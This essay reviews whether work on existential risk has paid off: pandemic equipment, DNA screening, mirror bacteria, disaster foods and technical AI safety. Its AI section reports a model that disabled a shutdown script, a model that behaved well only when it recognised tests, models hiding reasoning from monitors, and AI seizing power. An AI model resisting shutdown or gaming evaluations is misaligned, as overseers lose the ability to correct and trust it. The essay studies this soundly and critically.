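A filter that stops fine particles will stop any airborne pathogen, including a new one, and an attacker can't easily design a virus to get through it. Reusable respirators have a soft rubber facepiece and replaceable filters. To pass the US fit test, a half-mask must keep out at least 99% of the test particles, but OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, assumes it will cut exposure only tenfold in ordinary use.

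How much a worker inhales also depends on how long she wears it:

| Reduction while wearing it | Worn for all of her exposure | Worn for 90% | Worn for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10% of the germs get through | 19% | 55% |
| 50 times | 2% | 12% | 51% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 10% | 50% |

Snyder-Beattie and Alley wanted somebody to design a suit that would protect against a direct hit of anthrax and be cheap enough for the American government to buy 100 million of them. But someone who takes off her equipment for half of her exposure gains almost nothing from a better filter. Comfort and clean air at home probably matter more, since few people would wear a respirator to bed.

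A trial during the COVID-19 pandemic is consistent with this. Mark Loeb and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,000 health workers to wear ordinary medical masks or N95 respirators (disposable masks with a high-grade filter) while caring for COVID-19 patients. About 10.5% of those assigned medical masks caught the disease, against 9.3% of those assigned N95s, a difference small enough to be chance. Many may have caught it away from the patients. The trial didn't test reusable respirators, and people might wear respirators more carefully if the disease killed half of those who caught it.

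A grantee called ProEquip is now working towards a real version of the stockpile in the six-link example, with enough equipment for essential workers in the United States. It appears in *10 big projects for reducing bio x-risk*, a later list from the team that Snyder-Beattie leads at Coefficient Giving. The list's target is for at least three countries, with a combined population of 500 million, to hold six months' supply for all critical workers by the end of 2027.

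The same list includes work on protecting people at home if a pathogen persisted in the air outdoors. Its author's colleagues cut the number of the hardest-to-filter particles in a room about thirtyfold with little more than tape and towels. The target is a thousandfold reduction that untrained households can maintain for a week.

The weakest part of the plan is probably how people would behave once the equipment arrives, and drills at a few power stations would be a cheap way to find out more. Snyder-Beattie and Alley warn that a rival country might see a purchase of 100 million suits as preparation for biological war, so they suggest that the maker sell the suits worldwide.

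### Ultraviolet light

A lamp can disinfect the air of a whole room without anyone having to wear protective equipment. Hospitals have used ultraviolet light against germs for decades, but the usual wavelength harms skin and eyes, so people have to stay out of the beam. Far-ultraviolet light, at about 222 nanometres, barely gets through the dead outer layer of the skin. It can still damage viruses because they are so small that the light reaches their genes.

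In 2022, Ewan Eadie and colleagues continuously sprayed bacteria into a room-sized chamber ventilated at three air changes an hour. Five far-ultraviolet lamps, running within the American exposure guidelines for skin, cut the level of live bacteria by 98.4%. Ventilation alone would have needed another 184 air changes an hour to match that. Manuela Buonanno and colleagues then tried four lamps in an animal laboratory room where people were working, and measured a 99.8% reduction in an airborne mouse virus.

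These are excellent results for air, but an evaluator would want to know how many fewer people fall ill. Researchers in South Australia fitted an older kind of ultraviolet air cleaner in parts of four care homes and compared infections with the units on and off. Residents had about 9% fewer respiratory infections with the units on, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial is weak evidence about the newer lamps, but it shows how much of the benefit measured in air can fail to carry over to patients. Residents also infect each other in bedrooms, and at close range before the light has had time to work.

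If the lamps covered the places where 40% of infections happen and prevented 80% of those, they would prevent 32% of all infections. An outbreak in which each patient would otherwise infect 1.4 others would die out, because each would infect only 0.95 on average. If each patient would otherwise infect three others, that number would fall to about two, and the outbreak would continue more slowly.

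The main weakness is therefore how few buildings have the lamps. Companies already sell them, and in 2023 ASHRAE, a society of building engineers, published a standard that lets a building count air cleaning of this kind towards the clean air it should supply during an epidemic. But the standard is voluntary until a law or building code adopts it, and a landlord pays for lamps that mostly protect other people. The lamps also produce some ozone, which irritates the lungs, so buildings need decent ventilation too.

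### Sequencing for unknown pathogens

Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect a virus that nobody was looking for, whereas an ordinary laboratory test checks for a pathogen chosen in advance. Snyder-Beattie and Alley wanted a small team to sequence samples from volunteer travellers, and thought that even 100 random samples a day could make a big difference in some scenarios. They estimated that this would cost less than $50 million a year.

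How soon 100 samples a day would detect a pathogen depends on how fast it spreads. Suppose travellers are as likely to be infected as anyone else and the test never misses an infected person. If the number of people infected doubles every three days, the team will on average have found its first case by the time 0.23% of people are infected, which is about 18 million worldwide. If the disease made people seriously ill within days, doctors would have noticed it long before then. If the number infected doubles every 30 days and the disease spreads before causing noticeable symptoms, the team will on average find its first case when fewer than two million people are infected, about eleven months before half the world would be. The plan is therefore most useful against a slow pathogen with late symptoms, which is also the kind that existing systems are worst at catching.

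Something similar has worked for a known virus. Starting in 2021, the American health agency CDC and the companies Ginkgo Bioworks and XpresCheck took nasal swabs from volunteers arriving at airports. They found two new coronavirus subvariants 7 and 43 days before anyone else in the country reported them. Because the laboratory was looking for the coronavirus, this is better evidence that the sampling works than that the program could detect something unknown.

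Sewage can be tested instead of swabs, because one bottle holds traces from a whole city. Readers of the 2022 list suggested collecting it from airports. The difficulty is that any one virus is heavily diluted. As an invented example, suppose one fragment in 100 million comes from a virus when 1% of a city is infected. A laboratory that reads a billion fragments per run will then see ten from the virus. If only 0.01% of the city is infected, it will see one every ten runs on average. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project at the nonprofit SecureBio, has been sequencing municipal sewage and writing software to flag signs of genetic engineering, such as a known virus's genes joined to a sequence that doesn't belong there.

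Even a perfect warning system only gives officials time to act. A few unusual genetic fragments in sewage are weak grounds for closing an airport, so officials would want confirmation from patients, who may not yet have symptoms. Getting it might take most of the weeks that the warning had gained. Deciding when to act seems to be the weakest step, and governments could partly fix it by agreeing beforehand which findings would trigger which actions.

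### Screening DNA orders

DNA screening has gone furthest into law since the 2022 list, which didn't include it. Suppliers check both the customer and the sequence ordered. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy from an American think tank, considered more than 200 other points at which to stop an attacker and found none as promising as screening. Almost every route to an engineered pathogen needs synthetic DNA, and an order shows who the customer is and what they want to make. There are only about 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA, a quarter in the United States and a third in China.

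Screening software already works on clear cases. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* compares six screening tools on sequences that NIST, the American standards agency, selected as plainly dangerous or plainly harmless. It reports that all six were good at catching the dangerous ones, and that most disagreements came from different readings of the official guidelines. NIST tried to leave out ambiguous sequences, which made the test easier.

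Suppliers have done much worse. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes a 2024 test in which Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported sending disguised orders connected to a regulated virus to 38 companies, 36 of which were willing to fill them. Twelve of the companies belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members screen voluntarily. The consortium said that its members had screened the orders correctly, and called the study misleading because the companies knew that the orders came from well-known laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. If so, the test doesn't show how the companies would treat a stranger, but it does suggest that someone with a job at a respected laboratory could get similar orders filled. Such a person may also have the skill to use what arrives. IFP adds that several unpublished studies found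 screening inadequate across the industry, but outsiders can't check them.

Earlier arithmetic on DNA suppliers showed that an attacker who can try ten suppliers, or who knows which ones don't screen, can succeed even when compliance is high. IFP disagrees that one careless supplier undoes the rest. Its strategy aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, with 90% correctly identifying dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If these are independent, an attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 28% chance of success, because 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. That is his total chance if a supplier that refuses him reports him and the police find him, but if nobody reports him, ten attempts give him a 96% chance.

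IFP's own model, which also includes deterrence, finds that moving from 10% to 20% coverage adds almost no benefit, and that the benefits grow quickly above 50 to 60%. IFP cites LoJack, a hidden transmitter for tracing stolen cars, in support of partial coverage. Thefts fell sharply in American cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one. But at 2% coverage, a thief who steals 50 cars has a 64% chance of taking at least one with a transmitter, while someone who places five orders for DNA runs far less risk. The comparison supports hiding which suppliers screen, but gives little reason to settle for low coverage.

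Suppliers pay for screening, but the benefit goes to everybody else. Checking the sequence is cheap, while checking the customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI in one study that IFP cites. Suppliers who screen have asked governments to require their competitors to screen too. In June 2026, scientists, technologists and former officials called for a legal duty to screen in an open letter, reproduced in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

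On 5 November 2026, 15 months after its own deadline, the White House issued a national screening policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out the main rules:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with software that NIST has verified. They must also check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for eight years or more.
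- Benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that verified software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It's a large improvement on the 2024 rules, which relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves, and its reporting duty deals with attackers who try again. But a later president can revise the policy, and anyone spending private money can still buy from an uncertified supplier. Private purchases are the biggest weakness in the American plan, since few terrorists have federal grants. Certification may even help attackers a little. Grant holders need to know which suppliers are certified, so attackers can probably find out too and buy elsewhere. For this reason, IFP warns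 against public lists of suppliers that screen.

Two bills in Congress could close the gap. The Senate bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening by all gene synthesis providers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Foreign suppliers are a separate problem, but Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that they may adopt screening without a treaty because they want to sell to Americans. IFP knows of a German supplier that adopted better software because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. One supplier is weak evidence, but it shows how American rules could influence screening abroad.

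Technology may weaken the whole approach. The staff of Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that runs a DNA security programme and helped to write the IFP strategy, welcomed the new policy the day after its release. But in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) acknowledge that new laboratory methods mean that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, and that AI agents may defeat many current checks. They are funding better screening, but say they would give it lower priority if it stopped being robust. As far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

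Of the four questions, screening does fairly well on what the work produced and who acted differently. A tester can measure what changed by sending the same disguised orders before and after October 2027. But nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so a future without such attacks wouldn't show whether the policy worked.

### Mirror bacteria

Scientists are trying to prevent the hazard of mirror bacteria, which don't exist yet. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from molecules of the opposite handedness throughout.

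A mirror-image bacterium might be very dangerous because living things recognise each other's molecules by shape. Immune systems might fail to notice it, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It could then spread through soil and water and infect people, animals and crops. However, it would be handicapped by being able to digest fewer of the nutrients around it.

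CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that in December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror organisms. Their article appeared in *Science* alongside a 299-page technical report. They judged that the ability to make a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would take major advances and a lot of money. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* says that several of them had seen mirror organisms as a long-term scientific goal until their own analysis persuaded them of the danger. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working towards a mirror cell but gave it up. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, said in 2025 that nearly everyone agreed mirror life was "a very, very bad idea" (quoted in Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*).

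It's harder to tell which funders have changed what they would fund. A funder can promise to reject such projects, but if scientists have stopped proposing them, there are no rejections to record.

Since then the discussion has moved to international bodies. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a summary on the Kazakh news site kz24.news, reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in 2026 that mirror life could have catastrophic consequences. In July the research institute RAND proposed a strategy for ensuring that nobody creates mirror life, and specialists met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss it. None of these warnings and proposals is binding on laboratories. The hope expressed in *10 big projects* is that every country that could develop the technology will have binding restrictions by the end of 2028. It estimates that only about ten people work on the problem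 full-time.

One difficulty is deciding where a ban should start. Mirror molecules resist digestion and tend to escape the immune system, so they could make long-lasting drugs, and the scientists who warned about mirror cells don't want to stop that work. But better tools for making mirror molecules also make a mirror cell easier to build. If a ban covered only whole cells, those tools could still be developed, and someone could then quickly complete the remaining steps.

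There is a good case that this is the clearest success so far in lowering existential risk directly. The scientists who changed their minds were among the few who might have done the work, and they have explained their reasons. Without a mirror bacterium, there is no need for a vaccine, respirator or alarm against one. The scientists' change of mind may also be a better answer to Snodin's question than any he received, to the extent that longtermist funders helped bring it about.

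But the size of the effect is almost impossible to check. It is roughly the product of three terms:

Risk removed = chance that somebody would have made one × chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe × share of that danger the warning removed

If there was a 20% chance that somebody would have made one this century and a 10% chance that making it would have caused a catastrophe, and the warning removed half the danger, then the warning lowered existential risk by one percentage point. That is nearly 40 times as much as the asteroid search lowered the estimated chance of a large impact. If the three figures are instead 2%, 1% and 10%, the reduction is 1 in 50,000, less than a tenth of the asteroid search's. Observations so far don't rule out either set of figures.

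The middle term is especially hard to estimate because someone would have to build a mirror bacterium to see how it behaves. British government advisers say the reversed molecules might help it evade the immune system but also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells, kz24.news reports. Scientists can test parts of the argument safely, for example by checking how immune cells respond to mirror proteins. The share removed is also uncertain, because others can continue the work even if prominent scientists agree to stop. In 2018, for example, He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of human babies, despite a broad consensus against it among his colleagues. Warning scientists widely also spreads the idea to people who hadn't heard of it.

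There is therefore unusually good evidence that the warning achieved its intermediate outcome, but very poor evidence that it achieved the final one. It still looks like a good bet, because it required only a long report, some meetings, and giving up a line of research that its own practitioners no longer want to pursue.

### Food without sunlight

A mirror bacterium that killed crops could make outdoor farming impossible for a year or more. A large nuclear war could do nearly as much damage if soot from burning cities filled the upper atmosphere and blocked sunlight. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than five billion people could starve after such a war between the United States and Russia. Resilient foods are foods that people could still produce in these conditions.

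The engineer David Denkenberger co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) to study foods that could feed people in a disaster. One of Snodin's respondents named some of these foods, such as seaweed, hardy crops, and protein from bacteria that live on natural gas or hydrogen and so need no sunlight.

Most of the results come from models. In 2024 Florian Jehn and colleagues, some of them at ALLFED, simulated seaweed growth after a nuclear war. They found that farms could expand within 9 to 14 months to produce the equivalent of 45% of the world's food demand. Only part of that would go directly to people, who can't live mainly on seaweed, and the rest would become animal feed and fuel. The simulation shows that the sea would be warm and bright enough for the seaweed to grow, but not whether damaged countries could find the rope, boats and workers in time.

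Factories already make protein from gas. A plant in Chongqing, designed to make 20,000 tonnes a year, opened in 2022 to supply fish feed. If about 70% of the product is protein and a person needs 50 grams a day, its output would meet the protein needs of roughly 770,000 people. Supplying eight billion people would take about 10,000 such plants, and builders would need steel, electricity and gas at a time when each might be scarce. A Finnish company, Solar Foods, opened a much smaller factory in 2024 that feeds its bacteria on hydrogen. These companies built their plants to sell feed and food in normal times, so ALLFED can't take much credit for them, but the plants show that the process works outside a laboratory.

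Planning for a food crisis costs less than building factories. In 2023 ALLFED and Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a Spanish-speaking research group, proposed a strategy for feeding Argentina after a sudden loss of sunlight. Argentina exports a great deal of food, so its choices would affect other countries. The government would still have to adopt the plan, rehearse it and put it into use in the first week of a nuclear winter.

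That early period is the weakest part of the plan, because factories and seaweed farms take months to build and people need food in the meantime. *10 big projects* therefore proposes that at least three major industrial economies increase their food stockpiles by a quarter by the end of 2027. A country with four months of food would gain one more month, which would make a difference if the first new factories opened in month five but very little if they opened in month nine. Trade could fail even sooner, because countries with food to spare may refuse to export it. A plan that works for the world as a whole could therefore leave importers with nothing.

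### Saving lives and preventing extinction

When ALLFED published a list of projects that needed funding, the researcher Michael Aird could see how they might save lives but asked how they would lower existential risk. One project would adapt ovens to burn wood so that people could keep warm if electricity and industry suddenly failed. Aird thought this might well save lives cheaply over the next few generations, but he found it hard to see why someone who cared mainly about the long-run future would prioritize it.

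He suggested several possible links between fewer deaths and lower existential risk. Fewer deaths might directly make extinction less likely, unless the chance of everyone dying was already very low. They might also make further wars and disasters less likely, or shorten the recovery, so that civilisation spent less time in a fragile state. Or ALLFED might be treating deaths and instability as a good proxy for existential risk, without having worked out how they lead to it.

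Denkenberger replied that the last was closest. ALLFED had no quantitative model of how much extinction, permanent collapse and a lasting change for the worse each mattered in these scenarios, or of how much its projects would help with each. He also thought that saving lives in the present generation was a compelling reason to do the work.

In support, he quoted the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who compares humanity to a sapling tended by someone who wants it to become a great redwood but knows almost nothing about trees. If the sapling loses 40% of its branches, or goes without water for 20% longer than ever before, it may survive, but that person can't be confident that it will still grow as tall. Beckstead argues that, similarly, nobody can be confident that a catastrophe that killed hundreds of millions of people would leave humanity's long-term progress unharmed.

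This is a fair reason to think that huge disasters carry some existential risk, but it's much less useful for choosing between projects, because almost anything that saves lives in a disaster would qualify. Five billion deaths from starvation would leave about three billion people alive, so ALLFED's case for existential risk depends on what the survivors would do next. They might fight over food, lose the skills that industry needs, or recover within a century. A project that prevents a war between nuclear powers over grain could matter far more for the long run than one that saves the same number of lives somewhere peaceful, but the two would look equal in a count of deaths.

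The refuges on Snyder-Beattie and Alley's list have the opposite problem. The pair guessed that one would cost $100 million to $300 million. If it held 1,000 people, that would be at least $100,000 per person for protection against a disaster that may never come, which is terrible value as a way of saving lives. But if a pathogen killed everybody outside, humanity's survival would depend on those 1,000 people. Someone who judged projects by how many deaths they were expected to prevent would fund the food research and probably never build the refuge.

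Denkenberger's proxy is therefore reasonable for comparing ways of feeding people, but misleading for a funder comparing food with refuges. ALLFED could improve on it by saying which of Aird's routes each project is meant to follow. Food stocks in nuclear-armed countries have a plausible route, which is preventing further wars. Denkenberger's reply gave no route for the wood-burning ovens, so the case for them rests on keeping people warm.

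## Has technical AI safety research lowered the risk from AI?

Technical AI safety research is work on AI systems themselves, such as training a model to be honest or inspecting what it computes. Researchers mostly test their methods on current models, and those methods may fail on the far more capable systems that pose the existential risk.

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) describes a Redwood Research project that spent months improving a program that flags text in which somebody gets injured. On ordinary test passages, the researchers cut the share it missed from 2.5% to 0.003%. The program improved much less against people who used software to help them fool it. They needed 26 minutes to find a passage it missed, compared with 13 minutes before. A dangerous AI system might look for gaps in its safeguards much as those people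 did.

A method that works on dangerous systems can't lower the risk unless the companies building those systems use it. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and they lose money if a method makes a model slower or less accurate. Hendrycks and Mazeika reported that most image classifiers are trained without adversarial training for such reasons. Companies adopt a method more readily when it also makes a model more useful. But revenue from useful models pays for building the next one, so the same method may lead to dangerous systems being built sooner.

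A safety method can raise the risk from AI if it also speeds up AI development. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method has a 30% chance of working on dangerous systems and a 50% chance of being adopted if it works, and that it would then remove 2% of the risk. On average, it removes 0.3% of the risk. If it also brings those systems forward by a month, and a month of preparation would have removed 0.5%, the method raises the risk overall. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, which is partly why people still argue about whether safety advocates sped AI up.

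### Christiano's answer

Paul Christiano helped develop training from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. In 2021 someone asked him what progress in AI safety research had reduced existential risk, which is nearly Snodin's question.

He replied that most of the work has indirect effects. He didn't expect anyone to deploy the field's algorithms directly, so their main value was helping people develop later ones and get some practice. To give a more definite answer, he imagined that AI suddenly became dangerous because the companies with the largest models received far more computing power. He then asked which existing safety work they would use.

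- They would probably train the system from human feedback, and it would help that their staff already knew how.
- Ideas for using AI to help people judge AI, such as having two models debate in front of a human, would help moderately.
- Research on adversarial training would make them more careful about how models fail on unusual inputs.
- Written arguments about deceptive AI would help staff notice warning signs and pause.
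- There was a modest chance that looking inside the model (interpretability) would reveal a serious problem in time to change course.

He thought the make-up of safety teams and the companies' governance would probably matter a lot too, but he found it harder to trace either to safety research.

This is a list of preparations, most of which lower the risk only if people use them when the danger comes. Human feedback is the most widely adopted of them, but it has also had the worst side effect. Developers used it to turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for, and the money helped fund more powerful models. Christiano also had a personal stake in the method he named first.

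### Nineteen arguments for looking inside

A neural network computes with billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the network, for example by finding which parts keep track of a person's name. Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) collects 19 arguments he had heard for why this work would lower existential risk. Nanda, who later led an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote the list in one to three hours and described its thoughts as scattered and early. The table lists the main arguments, with Segerie's replies.

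| Route | How it would lower the risk | Segerie's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up other alignment research | Researchers see why a model gives bad answers and fix it sooner | This depends on the other routes working, and could speed up capabilities research too |
| Auditing for deception | Inspectors find signs of deception inside the model | Far out of reach, and ordinary prompting is more likely to find it |
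| Auditing a finished model | Developers release only models that pass | Auditors already test behaviour and don't need to look inside |
| Evidence about feared failures | A real case of a hidden goal would test the theory and persuade sceptics | AI already bluffs at poker, and a convincing case would probably come too late |
| Using the tools during training | Training favours models that show honest reasoning inside | The model may learn to hide its reasoning from the tool |
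| Norms and regulation | Companies or governments require an inspection before release | Behavioural tests can do this now |
| Cooperation between developers | Rivals trust each other's systems once they can inspect them | Work on governance is more direct |

Of the routes, a small discussion group rated speeding up other research highest, followed by auditing for deception and auditing a finished model, and rated cooperation lowest. Nanda warned readers not to take the ratings seriously.

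He was more enthusiastic than most of the group about inspecting a model after training. A model gets no feedback on how its internal reasoning looks to inspectors, so even a skilled deceiver might not know how to hide from them. Training against the inspection tool would give it that feedback. Others thought that using a tool early in training might steer the model away from deception before it became skilled enough to cheat.

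### Segerie's objections

In most of his replies, Segerie argues that people can probably get whatever they want from interpretability more easily without it. In 2023, people found the faults in leading models by prompting them. Segerie knew of no public case in which a company had used interpretability in a leading commercial product.

He thought it hopeless to certify a model as safe by listing everything it represents and checking for dangerous items. A pattern that responds to guns may belong to a model that helps murderers or to one that filters violent pictures. The danger depends on how a model combines its abilities, which such a list doesn't show.

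Deception is harder still, for a reason he takes from the researcher Evan Hubinger. A factory cleaning robot has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. Similarly, a model might seize power when it first gets the chance without having contained any plan to do so, in which case even a complete search of the model beforehand would have found nothing.

Another objection is that interpretability mostly explains what people have already noticed, so it gives little help in predicting what future systems will do. For example, researchers first saw from ordinary tests that language models suddenly learn to copy repeated text during training, and only then found the mechanism, known as induction heads.

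He also thought interpretability research drew too many people away from better projects. At one training course in June 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects were on interpretability. He would have preferred more people to work on evaluations, technical questions in governance, or public outreach. He argued that even fully understanding AI systems would leave people in danger, since physicists fully understand atomic bombs and the bombs are still dangerous.

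Lastly, he feared that interpretability could do harm. It might give people a false sense of control, make companies look more responsible than they are, or advance AI capabilities, as the discovery of induction heads had already done by helping designers build better models. He has since mostly withdrawn the charge about capabilities, saying he was probably wrong, but he still couldn't name a technique from mechanistic interpretability that beat ordinary methods on a realistic task.

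Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied under Segerie's post that this was the wrong way to judge new science, because nobody can imagine what a breakthrough will make possible until it happens. That is true of breakthroughs, but the same argument would justify almost any research that interests somebody, so it doesn't help a funder choose between applicants.

Nanda largely agreed with Ngo. In a later review of his list, he wrote that it was better to have several routes in mind than to plan backwards from one fragile theory of change. This is reasonable if the routes fail independently, but both kinds of audit and the rules that would rely on them would fail if nobody could recognise dangerous reasoning inside a model.

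### Google DeepMind's change of plan

By late 2025 Nanda had come to agree with part of the criticism. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why he and his team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, programs that break a network's internal activity into separate patterns that people can name. They judged an autoencoder by how accurately it could rebuild the original activity from a few such patterns. Accuracy improved, but nobody knew how much was needed for any practical purpose.

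Researchers learned more from practical tests. They had predicted that a detector built from the patterns autoencoders find would work better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. The autoencoders were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, including a goal that researchers had hidden in a model.

The team now starts with a safety problem, picks a task on current models that would show progress on it, and tries the simplest methods first. For example, it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was solving maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that the model was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When told that shutdown took priority, the model complied every time. The team didn't need to look inside the network, as Segerie would have predicted.

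According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision for the field is "probably dead". Others regret the change. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers will now keep whatever beats simpler methods on a test and drop work that only produces understanding. A commenter on the team's post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to say in advance how their theories would change the world. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the progress in AI, and so helped to create the danger.

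The team accepts that some researchers should keep pursuing basic science, but thinks too many already do so because they enjoy it. Its change of plan is good evidence that its earlier work used the wrong measure, since people rarely announce such a mistake after a year of work.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

In 2025 interpretability found a fault that ordinary tests had missed. Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it, and the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. According to Nanda's team, the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one.

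A group at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey used steering, which typically starts by comparing a network's internal activity on two sets of text, here text that does and doesn't involve recognising a test. The difference gives a direction in the network's activity. When the researchers subtracted this direction while the model ran, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) stresses that this simple technique worked better than more complex ones.

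The true rate could be higher than 8%, because the steering only partly removed the model's awareness of tests. It could also be lower, because changing a network's activity might cause misbehaviour that the unaltered model would never show. More realistic tests might also have exposed the problem, though developers find it hard to write tests that a capable model can't recognise.

Anthropic still released the model in September 2025. The audit changed what the company knew about its own tests, but there is no sign that it changed the release decision. Lindsey's team went on to audit Claude Opus 4.5, so the company evidently thought the work worth repeating. In the emergency Christiano imagined, interpretability would reveal a serious problem and lead people to change course. Here it only revealed a problem, in a model that nobody expected to cause a catastrophe.

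### When a better model gets a better safety score

The false 0% is a new version of an older problem. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether AI safety tests measured anything other than general ability. They scored 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted total of those scores on which the models differed most. This total accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capabilities score.

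Then they calculated, for each safety test:

Capabilities correlation = rank correlation between capabilities score and safety score, across the models

The result is 100% if the two scores put the models in the same order, around 0% if the scores are unrelated, and negative if more capable models are less safe. They called anything below 40% low.

Two common tests of alignment with human preferences correlated strongly with the combined capability score. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which the public votes between two anonymous answers. The capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. This comparison slightly exaggerates how closely the alignment tests track capabilities, because a test usually correlates better with a combined total than with another single test. Scores on both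 alignment tests also correlated with the amount of computing used in training, at nearly the same percentages.

A company could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. And if a score would have risen with the next model anyway, a researcher who raises it this year has only made the improvement come sooner.

These figures are weaker evidence about existential risk than they seem, because both tests mainly measure whether people like the answers. A property can also be important even if its test correlates highly with capabilities, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a test good. They recommended reporting the capabilities correlation of every new safety test.

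The models in the study are now old, and developers now test directly for misbehaviour such as deception. These tests are closer to what people fear, but the Sonnet 4.5 audit showed that they have the same problem. A more capable model can recognise more of them as tests, and so score better without being any safer.

### Agents that do alignment research

Researchers can avoid part of this difficulty by comparing a model with itself before and after training, so that a larger model can't explain the improvement. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) uses this comparison to test whether AI agents can do alignment research. It covers ten known failures, including deception, flattery, power seeking, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

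For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five standard tests, and the agents shared their findings. They couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

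The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

Gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that goes from 40% honest answers to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of the gap closed across the benchmarks, so a method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. The scoring program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

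The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. Their top methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not been told about, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. In conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better on almost every failure.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in the field, to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was picked from about 150 attempts, some of which scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. A human with 150 attempts would surely have done better.

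In a second, fairer comparison, they started 30 runs from a human idea, which the agents could improve or abandon, and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both sets did about equally well, so the human ideas added nothing measurable, even when the agents could build on them.

An agent also costs much less than a researcher, at about $4 an hour compared with about $150. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost roughly $130, while one researcher working for eight hours costs $1,200. These figures exclude the cost of the graphics processors and of the people who built the benchmarks.

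In one trial that came closer to a real product, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. That version had been through some early alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual process. After training on only about 2,400 examples, it scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released version. Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic, which sells these models, so an independent replication would be valuable.

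This makes it less valuable for a newcomer to the field to propose fixes for failures that already have good benchmarks. In the formula for recruiting, the relative quality of a newcomer who does only that work may soon be close to zero. Somebody still has to notice new failures, build tests for them, and judge whether the tests measure the right thing. One more researcher probably adds most by doing these things, though they take judgement that newcomers usually lack.

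The failures that could end civilisation may be the hardest to test for. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated alignment research could go wrong even if no agent sabotages it. On questions where people can't easily judge an answer, the agents' work could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A developer would then release a dangerous system, confident that it was safe. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to questions like these.

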